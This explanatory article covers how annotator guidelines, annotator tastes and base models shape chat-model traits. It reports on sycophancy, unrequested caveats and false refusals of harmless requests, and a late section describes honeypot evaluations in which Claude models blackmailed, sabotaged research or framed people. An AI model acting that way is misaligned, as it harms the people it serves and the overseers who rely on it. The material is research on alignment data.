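# How crowdsourced conversation datasets shape the character of chat models

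## How conversation data turns a text predictor into an assistant

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that companies have trained to reply in the role of an assistant. Part of that training uses conversation datasets, which are collections of prompts and replies that volunteers, employees, paid contractors and ordinary users have written, ranked or rated. Anyone who does this work, paid or unpaid, is an annotator, and the guidelines are the written instructions that tell annotators how the assistant should behave or how to judge it. Chat models are known to flatter users, pile up caveats, lecture, refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones. People disagree about how much of this behavior comes from the annotators and their guidelines, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the data is used in training.

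### What a base model does with a question

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text, most of it from the internet. It estimates which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, and repeats this step to write a continuation. It continues a question the same way, so it may produce an answer or some other text that could plausibly follow.

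*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with further training on human data, and printed examples of both models' responses. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, none of them with a frog. When asked what a list does in a few lines of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper, and stopped there. InstructGPT told the frog story and explained the list, though its explanation was slightly wrong.

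OpenAI's researchers picked these prompts to show the contrast, but GPT-3 still answered the code question about half the time. It also did better when a few worked examples came before the request. Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but to GPT-3 with such examples in only 71%. So a base model can answer requests, especially with the right prompt, but not dependably. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) write in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* that Meta's base model LLaMA "does not follow instructions".

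### Learning from example replies

Demonstration data consists of example conversations whose assistant replies the model learns to imitate. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning being any further training of an already trained model. The task is still to predict the next token. What changes is the text, which now has markers for where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, and the scoring, which covers the assistant's words only. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on twelve such datasets. Their loss, the number that training pushes down, amounts to this:

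$$L = -\sum_{j \in A} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $A$ is the set of positions that belong to assistant replies, $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ in the conversation, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. The model still reads the user's words as context, but the sum leaves them out, so the model isn't trained to write like a user. It learns when to stop from an end marker after each reply.

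The training loss counts every token of a reply equally, whether it contributes to the substance or the manner. The model is therefore trained to imitate an opening compliment, a caveat or a closing safety reminder just as much as the fact the user asked for.

For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a large LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples. They wrote the answers to 200 of these themselves in a deliberately uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen prompts contained something toxic or malevolent, and for those they wrote replies that declined in part or in full and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. They did not train a comparison model on the other 987 examples, so it is hard to tell how much the thirteen refusals contributed to the 80%. Still,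 the experiment suggests that a few people writing for a short time can supply the whole manner of an assistant.

### Learning from choices between replies

Writing good replies is slow, and people usually find it easier to say which of two replies is better. Preference data consists of two or more replies to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine replies at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

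From these pairs developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, higher for replies that people would be likelier to choose. The usual starting assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. The loss for one pair is then

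$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\text{chosen}}$ and $y_{\text{rejected}}$ are the two replies, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance of the actual choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by two points, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores hard in the other direction. Only gaps matter. Adding five to every score would change nothing, so OpenAI fixed the zero point by convention, at the average score of its contractors' own demonstrations.

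A preference pair records which reply an annotator chose, but not why. The annotator may have picked it because it was accurate, longer, or kind, and the loss treats these cases alike. If chosen replies tend to contain more caveats than rejected ones, the reward model can learn to score caveats highly whether or not anyone meant to reward them. The choices are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and other contractors' choices 70% of the time.

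In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Taken too far, this leads the chat model into text unlike anything the annotators judged, where the scores are no longer reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts away from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the best possible result of this trade-off:

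$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the probability that the ideally trained model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Researchers call a model in this role a policy, which is why the symbol is $\pi$. On the right, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the chat model after demonstration training. The reward model produces the score $r(x,y)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. $Z(x)$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The new probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward.

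For a given prompt, the goal is to maximize the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's replies. This average equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which training cannot change, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

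Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two replies, one plain and one flattering, and that annotators pick the flattering one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of half a point. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal policy also gives the flattering reply 62% of the time. This rises to 73% with $\beta$ at 0.5 and to above 99% with $\beta$ at 0.1. A mild preference among annotators can therefore become a near-constant habit in the model, depending on the value of $\beta$, which annotators never see.

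Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a reply that model would never write stays at probability zero whatever its reward. Preference training of this kind therefore amplifies or suppresses what the starting model already does. In practice this is only a tendency, because real models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero and real training runs only approximate the optimum.

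Rafailov and colleagues' main contribution was to rearrange the formula so that it expresses the reward through the ratio of new to old probabilities. The awkward factor $Z(x)$ then cancels out of the pairwise loss, and developers can train the chat model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the same optimum. Developers also combine the training steps in different ways. OpenAI used demonstrations first and then preferences, while LIMA used only demonstrations. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used no human demonstrations and started from a model that already behaved as if each conversation began with sample dialogues with a helpful assistant.

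### Persona and trait

Here, a trait is a pattern in a model's replies that a reader can check in the text. A persona is the stable set of traits a model shows when it answers as the assistant. Both terms describe output. Calling a model sycophantic means that its replies often agree with or praise the user when a correction or qualification is called for. It does not imply that the model wants approval or feels anything.

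InstructGPT's contractors worked in much the same way. They graded each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed an opinion, expressed a moral judgment or gave harmful advice. Moral judgments were so rare in the replies that the researchers found no significant difference between models.

Three more traits matter throughout. Hedging means qualifying an answer with caveats, expressed uncertainty or several viewpoints. Moralizing means adding moral judgment or warnings that the user did not ask for. A false refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Ouyang and colleagues give an early example of hedging. They asked two models what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT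 replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might be knocked over, crack or be obliterated. Such a reply is evidence of a trait only when the same pattern appears across many prompts, and more often than in a comparison model.

### Who wrote the replies, and who only ranked them

The datasets in this debate differ most in where the assistant's replies came from. In some, people wrote them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages and ranked one another's assistant replies. The dataset card lists 35 languages, but English and Spanish account for 71% of the messages.

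Databricks, a software company, invited its employees to write the prompts and replies for the Dolly dataset. It told them not to use generative AI and kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi acknowledged that the sample, close to 5,000 people in 40 countries, was mostly men at a tech company and included very few doctors or musicians. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots*, skilled annotators wrote that dataset's 10,000 examples, modeled on OpenAI's demonstrations. In LIMA, by contrast, most of the "assistant" replies are popular forum posts and how-to articles whose writers had no assistant in mind.

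In other datasets, models wrote the replies and people only chose between them. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the better reply in conversations about helpfulness and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations, where the task was to provoke bad behavior. Developers have to treat the replies picked in red-teaming as the ones to avoid. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a public website where visitors vote between replies from two chat models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reports 42,000 votes in the site's first two months.

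An annotator who ranks replies has less influence over the assistant's character than one who writes them. If both replies are full of caveats, the ranking can't show that the annotator dislikes caveats. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), an audit of seven preference datasets, therefore distinguishes measurable preferences, which are features that differ between the replies being compared, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which reply annotators chose.

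The candidate replies shown to annotators limit which preferences a dataset can record. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations that touch on values, but PRISM drew its replies from 21 models, while Community Alignment had one model produce four replies reflecting diverse values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, defends this design by arguing that models' default replies are too alike to show how people's preferences differ.

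ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT and other chatbots and then posted publicly. Chatbots wrote the replies and nobody ranked them, but developers still used them as demonstrations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) introduced the best-known result, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on these conversations. The Decoder's *Vicuna* reports that about 70,000 were used.

| Dataset | Who wrote the replies | Who judged them | Size | Year | Source |
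|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT data | About 40 contractors (demonstrations); OpenAI's models (ranked replies) | The contractors | About 13,000 demonstration prompts and 33,000 ranking prompts | 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers from MTurk and Upwork | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | 2022 | Bai and colleagues |
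| OpenAssistant (OASST1) | Volunteers, apart from a small synthetic share | Volunteers | 161,443 messages, 69,614 of them assistant replies | 2023 | Kilcher and colleagues |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | No ranking | About 15,000 prompt-and-reply records | 2023 | Databricks |
| LIMA | Forum and wikiHow contributors (750); the researchers and an existing task collection (250) | Forum voters and the researchers, by selection | 1,000 examples | 2023 | Zhou and colleagues |
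| No Robots | Skilled annotators | No ranking | 10,000 examples | 2023 | Hugging Face |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chatbots | No ranking; users chose what to share | About 70,000 conversations in the set behind Vicuna | 2023 | The Decoder |
| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Many different chat models | Anonymous visitors | 42,000 votes by June 2023 | 2023 onward | LMSYS |
| PRISM | 21 models | Recruited annotators | Median of 6 conversations per annotator | 2024 | Movva and colleagues; *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
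| Community Alignment | One model, four replies per prompt | Recruited annotators; 66% of comparisons not in English | Median of 26 conversations per annotator; 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each | 2025 | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |

A small number of people can produce much of a crowdsourced dataset. Anthropic found that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of its data, and a small group of heavy contributors also wrote a significant share of OpenAssistant. With so few contributors, a rule that everyone follows or a taste that a few people share could noticeably affect how a model behaves.

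### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three explanations for where the assistant's character comes from. The first is that it comes from the guidelines, because annotators write and choose responses as instructed, and the model learns the instructions indirectly from their work. The second is that it comes from the annotators' own tastes, because the guidelines leave most choices to them. The third is that the character already existed, and the dataset only selects it from those latent in the base model or copies it from another chatbot's text.

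## The case that written guidelines set the character

According to the first explanation, the assistant's character comes from the instructions that annotators read before they write or judge replies. The chat model is trained on the annotators' replies without the instructions, so it learns to imitate even a warning that someone added only to satisfy a rule.

Two observations make this plausible. Developers asked in writing for many of the habits that users later complained about. Guidelines are also common to everyone on a project, whereas personal habits differ and partly cancel out. Suppose the guidelines call for a caveat in a share $g$ of replies, and annotator $i$ departs from that share by $t_i$. A model that imitates the pooled replies will then add caveats at a rate of about

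$$g + \sum_i w_i t_i$$

where $w_i$ is the annotator's share of the data. If the departures are independent, average zero and have standard deviation $s$, the sum has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. For 13,500 volunteers with equal shares, that is less than 1% of $s$, so the guidelines are nearly all that remains. For 20 people who each supply 4% of a dataset, which is close to the situation at Anthropic, it is about 18%. But only individual quirks cancel. A taste that most annotators share survives however many of them there are.

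### OpenAssistant's rules

OpenAssistant is a good test case because its rules are public and unusually specific. LAION, the nonprofit that hosted the project, published *Guidelines* for volunteers who wrote prompts or replies, or ranked other people's work. The table pairs each main rule with the trait it should produce if volunteers obeyed it and the model learned from their work.

| Rule for volunteers | Trait it should produce |
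|---|---|
| Stay polite and respectful, even to a rude user, and sound friendly | Warmth, with little pushback against hostility |
| Give only information that credible sources support, and flag anything unverified | Hedging about facts |
| Point out the dangers when a user wants advice on a high-risk topic such as medicine, law or chemistry | Warnings the user did not ask for |
| On those topics, add that a language model can be wrong and that the user should not act without a professional's opinion | Disclaimers about itself and referrals to experts |
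| If a user asks for an opinion, give at least two common viewpoints and present neither as the assistant's own | Neutrality |
| If the user insists, explain that the assistant has no personal opinions by default | Denial of having views |
| Ask for clarification when a request is unclear | Questions before answers |
| Do not dodge a question unless it violates a guideline | Compliance |
| When ranking, mark down replies that lack adequate warnings or caveats | More hedging, this time through preference data |
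| When ranking, place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer and above a wrong one | Readiness to admit ignorance |

Several of these rules could apply to the same answer. A volunteer who answered a question about a drug had to name the dangers, mention that language models make mistakes, tell the user to see a professional first, and flag any unverified information. A model that learned from such answers would sound very cautious about medicine, even if nobody involved preferred caution.

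The right-hand column includes neither flattery nor moralizing. LAION told volunteers to be polite, but it had no rule telling them to praise or agree with users, and it told them to leave out opinions unless a user requested them. If the guidelines set the character, a model trained on this data should hedge a lot, flatter very little, and moralize only when its warnings become disapproving. Frequent flattery from such a model would count against the explanation.

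LAION applied the guidelines at more than one stage. After one volunteer wrote a reply, others rated it and ranked it against competing replies. LAION told the rankers to judge replies by how well they followed the guidelines and to set personal beliefs aside. Kilcher and colleagues also ran a leaderboard on which many of a reply's points depended on how other volunteers judged it, so volunteers who wanted points had a reason to follow the guidelines.

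The labels for guideline violations, though, covered only personal information, hate speech, sexual content, inappropriate messages and messages in the wrong language. No label recorded whether a medical answer included the required warning, or whether an answer to a question about opinions gave a second viewpoint, so enforcing those rules depended mostly on the rankers.

### Warnings instead of refusals

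Kilcher and colleagues based their safety rules on informed consent, the medical principle that patients may accept a risk once they understand it. They wanted the assistant to draw attention to dangerous activities and explain its own weaknesses, such as making things up, rather than reject whole categories of requests. It was to discourage and deny only requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content.

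LAION also told prompt writers not to make requests that left the assistant no choice but to refuse. This rule would help keep harmful material out of a public dataset, but it also removed chances for volunteers to show the model how to refuse. A dataset that follows the rule should contain few refusals and many warnings. A model trained only on that data should answer most requests, including some it ought to reject, and attach a caution. It is uncertain how rare refusals must be before a model stops learning them, since LIMA's model responded safely to most sensitive prompts after training on examples that included just thirteen full or partial refusals.

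The project's own evidence that the guidelines worked is a single sentence, in which Kilcher and colleagues write that they observed "a high degree of consistency" between their trained models' outputs and the guidelines. They give no measurement and do not describe how they checked. Their benchmarks cover skills such as commonsense reasoning, coding and following instructions, and they report no counts of caveats or viewpoints.

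Testing whether the guidelines shaped a model's character would require prompts for each rule and a comparison model with the same base but different conversation data. Without that comparison, a polite model that adds warnings might have learned both habits elsewhere. This is a real possibility because one of the released models, a version of Falcon, was trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and other datasets, including conversations from the Vicuna set, in which a chatbot wrote the replies.

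### What other developers told their annotators

OpenAI changed its instructions to contractors over the course of the project. While labeling InstructGPT's training data, contractors were told to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. The longest excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed comes from the final evaluations, so it isn't the text that shaped the model. A reader who assumed it was would expect a more cautious model than OpenAI was asking for.

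OpenAI defined "helpful," "truthful" and "harmless" through examples. A helpful reply used clear language, answered the question the user meant to ask and did not ramble. A truthful reply corrected false assumptions. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, contractors had to count "It's not totally clear" as misleading, because the reply should have rejected the premise. A harmless reply treated people with kindness, avoided abusive language and gave no bad real-world advice. These rules discourage hedging about a false premise and agreeing with a user who is wrong.

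Besides giving workers written instructions, OpenAI screened applicants by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better, with a soft cutoff at 75%. It also had them write replies to delicate prompts and looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. Because the company chose people whose judgment already resembled its own, the effects of its guidelines are hard to separate from those of the workers' own tastes.

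The main text and appendix of Anthropic's paper give different impressions. In the main text, Bai and colleagues write that they largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But they told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest replies.

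The appendix contains much more direction for the helpfulness task. Anthropic linked to a page of expanded instructions, which required the assistant to be polite and friendly at all times, to refuse highly inappropriate requests politely, and to be appropriately humble. On important or sensitive questions, it had to be even humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. In one worked example, a user wanted to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic criticized replies that asked for a description of the pets, cited an invented website, quoted an invented statistic, or claimed that the assistant had a son with animals. It approved of a reply that recommended a slow, controlled introduction and a vet or trainer if serious problems arose. In another, a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic preferred a rough estimate with an explanation of the model's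 limits to a bare statement that it could not search the internet.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also sent its regular workers suggestions over Slack. It encouraged them to get the model to admit to being an AI, and to check that it contradicted the user when asked nonsense, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. The company talked with these workers daily and discussed difficult cases, so some of the guidance was probably never published. Anthropic left less to the workers' intuition than the paper's main text suggests, at least on humility, politeness and referrals to experts.

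Harmlessness was different, because Anthropic did not define harm for its red-teaming workers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The auditors read 4,200 of the replies marked as preferred, a random tenth of the harmlessness conversations they were studying. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

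This apparent failure of guidelines could also show annotators following a short instruction literally. Anthropic asked them which reply was more harmful, and a string of punctuation is less harmful than advice on theft. It did not ask them to look for a good refusal, and often neither reply contained one. A short instruction can therefore have large effects that its writers did not intend. It would be hard for a model to learn the polite refusal in Anthropic's expanded instructions from data in which fewer than one in eight preferred replies was acceptable.

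Databricks gave its employees very little direction about manner. Its chief executive told Tech Brew, "We're trying to show the model how to behave," but the instructions that Databricks describes are mainly about which kinds of task to write and where the text could come from. Employees received a brief description of the task and some examples, and could use no web source except Wikipedia. The company warned that employees might follow such short guidelines less rigorously. Halfway through, employees were given the option of answering colleagues' questions, but only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. That rule could still affect the assistant's manner, because it would tend to produce confident answers and few admissions of ignorance. The model would have to learn most other traits from whatever employees wrote by habit.

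The No Robots dataset card does not include the annotators' instructions, and Hugging Face left its fields on the annotation process and the annotators blank. In the one example the card prints, an opening instruction describes a chatbot called Bunny as timid and unsure, so Bunny stutters through answers about history and business and keeps adding that it might be wrong. A model trained on this example should learn to follow a character description, not necessarily to be timid by default. Counting caveats in a dataset without reading the prompts would miss this difference.

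Machine learning papers often left out labeling instructions before chat models. The papers examined in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) included 45 whose researchers had collected original human labels. Twenty-one of these described instructions with formal definitions or examples, and about half gave too little information to tell what instructions the labelers had received. When guidelines are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer requested a trait or the annotators supplied it.

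Some guidelines also leave the choice to the annotators. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies annotators, says the aim is to find out which responses people prefer and why. It calls for helpful, accurate and safe responses, but it also presents human expectations as the standard for the model. An annotator who follows such instructions faithfully will record personal taste, so these guidelines shape the model's character through the annotators' own preferences.

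### Conflicting rules and ignored rules

Even detailed guidelines leave decisions open when two rules conflict. LAION told volunteers to keep replies concise, yet a medical answer needed several cautions. It told rankers to penalize both replies that lacked adequate caveats and replies that buried the information under superfluous details. Accuracy and helpfulness came first, but rankers still had to decide whether a third warning was needed or superfluous. A progress bar under the website's reply box added some pressure to write longer messages.

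The rules on opinions also conflict. Volunteers had to avoid dodging questions, but when asked for an opinion, they had to give at least two viewpoints and adopt none. A user who wants a recommendation may see that as a dodge. LAION specifies what to do if the user insists, so the outcome is predictable. It gives no such instruction for the conflict over length, so two careful volunteers could follow the same rules and write very different answers.

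OpenAI's evaluation instructions dealt more explicitly with conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Contractors had to favor the more truthful and harmless reply in most cases. They had to favor the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes field such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to imagine which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. These decisions again depended on the annotator's taste, although imagining a customer assistant probably steered annotators toward courteous replies.

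Annotators also failed to follow some rules they had seen. In its expanded instructions, Anthropic told workers to check facts and to treat web links with great suspicion, because the model had no internet access and often invented links. Workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, which Bai and colleagues call one of the simplest lies to expose. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking in practice. Overall, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

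LAION prohibited OpenAssistant volunteers from pasting in text from ChatGPT without editing it, but some did so anyway. The project banned those it caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. This conflicted with the rule on high-risk topics, which required volunteers to remind users that they were talking to a language model. A volunteer who followed that rule in nearly the same words as ChatGPT risked losing the message.

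These cases suggest that annotators follow a rule more readily when it takes little effort and other people can see whether they did. Adding a warning takes one sentence, and a ranker notices at once if it is missing. Checking a link or a statistic takes longer, and a false one looks like a true one. If this is right, guidelines should be better at producing politeness, disclaimers and a second viewpoint than at producing accuracy. None of the projects tested this directly, but it would help explain how a model could sound careful and still make things up.

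### Training on a written character

Developers have since written much longer descriptions of the character they want and trained models on them, relying less on crowdworkers. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a counterpart called the Model Spec. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using the constitution at Anthropic. They measured how often models misbehaved in honeypots, which are staged scenarios in which an AI can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

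One of their comparisons closely resembles the situation of an annotator with guidelines. They used Claude to generate about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a temptation of this kind, and kept only those in which it resists. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had Claude generate new replies under extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted those instructions before training, so the trained model never saw the guidelines. The assistant resisted in these transcripts too, but it more often gave its ethical reasons. Training on the replies from the best version of the instructions lowered misbehavior to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

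This is better evidence for the effect of written instructions than any of the crowdsourced projects offer, because the instructions changed while the writer and the type of scenario stayed the same. It also shows a weakness in the older method, since the model learned little from the first dataset even though every transcript showed the desired behavior. OpenAssistant gave its volunteers mostly rules about behavior, with few reasons. A volunteer who adds a warning because the topic is medicine may not explain when a warning matters. If reasons matter as much for caveats as they did for blackmail, a model could learn to attach warnings to medical vocabulary without learning to judge the risk.

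Kutasov and colleagues got their best result from conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. These conversations look nothing like the honeypots. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior to about 1%, as did a honeypot dataset 28 times larger. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. LAION and Databricks had nobody revising every reply against the guidelines in this way, and paying people to do so would have been expensive. The gap between 1% and 19% gives some idea of how much of a document's effect can be lost when writers follow it only loosely.

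The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Using a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. AI models had written the documents and stories, so a description of a character can change behavior without any annotator demonstrating that behavior. Documents also taught models what the constitution contains better than conversations with the same content did.

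Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original misbehavior implies a limit on what guidelines can do. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in the honeypots the model acted on its own with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting it fell back on expectations from its earlier training on general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when they gave the AI a name other than Claude. On this account, guidelines govern the model's behavior in situations that the training data covers, but elsewhere it can show a character from its earlier training, as the third explanation would predict.

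The experiments involved no crowdworkers and measured blackmail and sabotage, so they do not show how much the guidelines of 2022 and 2023 contributed to hedging or flattery. The researchers also worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and do not fully understand why documents work better than conversations as training data. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". They had learned the written character partly as information about Claude and did not fully apply it to themselves.

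## The case that annotators' tastes set the character

Guidelines leave many choices to annotators, and some datasets are collected with very little guidance. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two replies without knowing which models wrote them. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) compares this to a blind taste test and notes that voters never have to define what makes a reply good. If annotators' tastes set the assistant's character, preferences that nobody wrote down, such as liking bullet points or disliking jokes, decide these votes. A model trained on the votes then learns whichever preferences are common.

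An annotator's taste can shape the model only if the replies being compared differ in the relevant way and other annotators tend to share that taste, because individual quirks largely cancel out. If shared tastes do shape the model, annotators should reliably favor some features that weren't in their instructions. Researchers look for such features with dataset audits, which measure the traits a dataset contains or rewards.

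### Finding tastes that nobody listed

Movva and colleagues devised a method for finding annotators' tastes without specifying them in advance. An auditor who only counted lists or jokes in chosen and rejected replies would miss any tastes they had not thought to look for. The researchers first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because annotators might choose those replies for their correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect.

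They then turned each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each pair they subtracted one embedding from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

The difference captures how replies A and B diverge, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers. To make it readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few active features. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active per pair on average. With so few available, each feature tends to represent a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as emojis against no emojis. None of the steps so far uses human choices, so the features describe only measurable preferences.

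To name each feature, the researchers next showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asked it to describe the contrast. To check the description, they had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, apply it to 300 other pairs. They kept the feature only if those judgments correlated significantly with the feature's actual values.

Only then did they bring in the annotators' choices, using a logistic regression:

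$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the replies, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen at a given difference in length. Without the length term, a preference for long replies could be mistaken for a preference for lists, because replies with lists are often longer. The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, the predicted chance that annotators choose the reply with more of the feature.

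Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict annotators' choices using AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that response A won than to a random pair that response B won. Guessing yields 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. By the researchers' calculation, the features, which are contrasts that a person can read and name, recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. The features also fit the reasons that some annotators in Community Alignment gave for their choices. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random.

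A feature can predict annotators' choices without reflecting their tastes, though. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even when users ask about it.

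Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of traits. For each pair, an AI annotator picks the reply that shows a given trait more, or declares a tie. The researchers then compare its picks with the human choices. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI annotator picked one reply, and Cohen's kappa measures how far the two sets of choices agree beyond chance:

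$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is how often people chose the reply with more of the trait, and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance, which is 0.5 because the order of the replies is random.

In an invented example, two replies differ in formatting in 60% of pairs, and people pick the more formatted reply in 64% of those pairs. Kappa is then (0.64 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.28, and the strength is 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.17. The strength equals the gap between the share of all pairs in which people favored formatting (38.4%) and the share in which they went against it (21.6%). A trait that differs in only 20% of pairs but is preferred in 92% of them has the same strength. The measure therefore indicates how much a trait matters across a whole dataset, but it is a poor guide to how strongly people feel about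 the trait when it comes up. It also does not hold length constant, so the results for lists and length overlap.

### Length, lists and jokes

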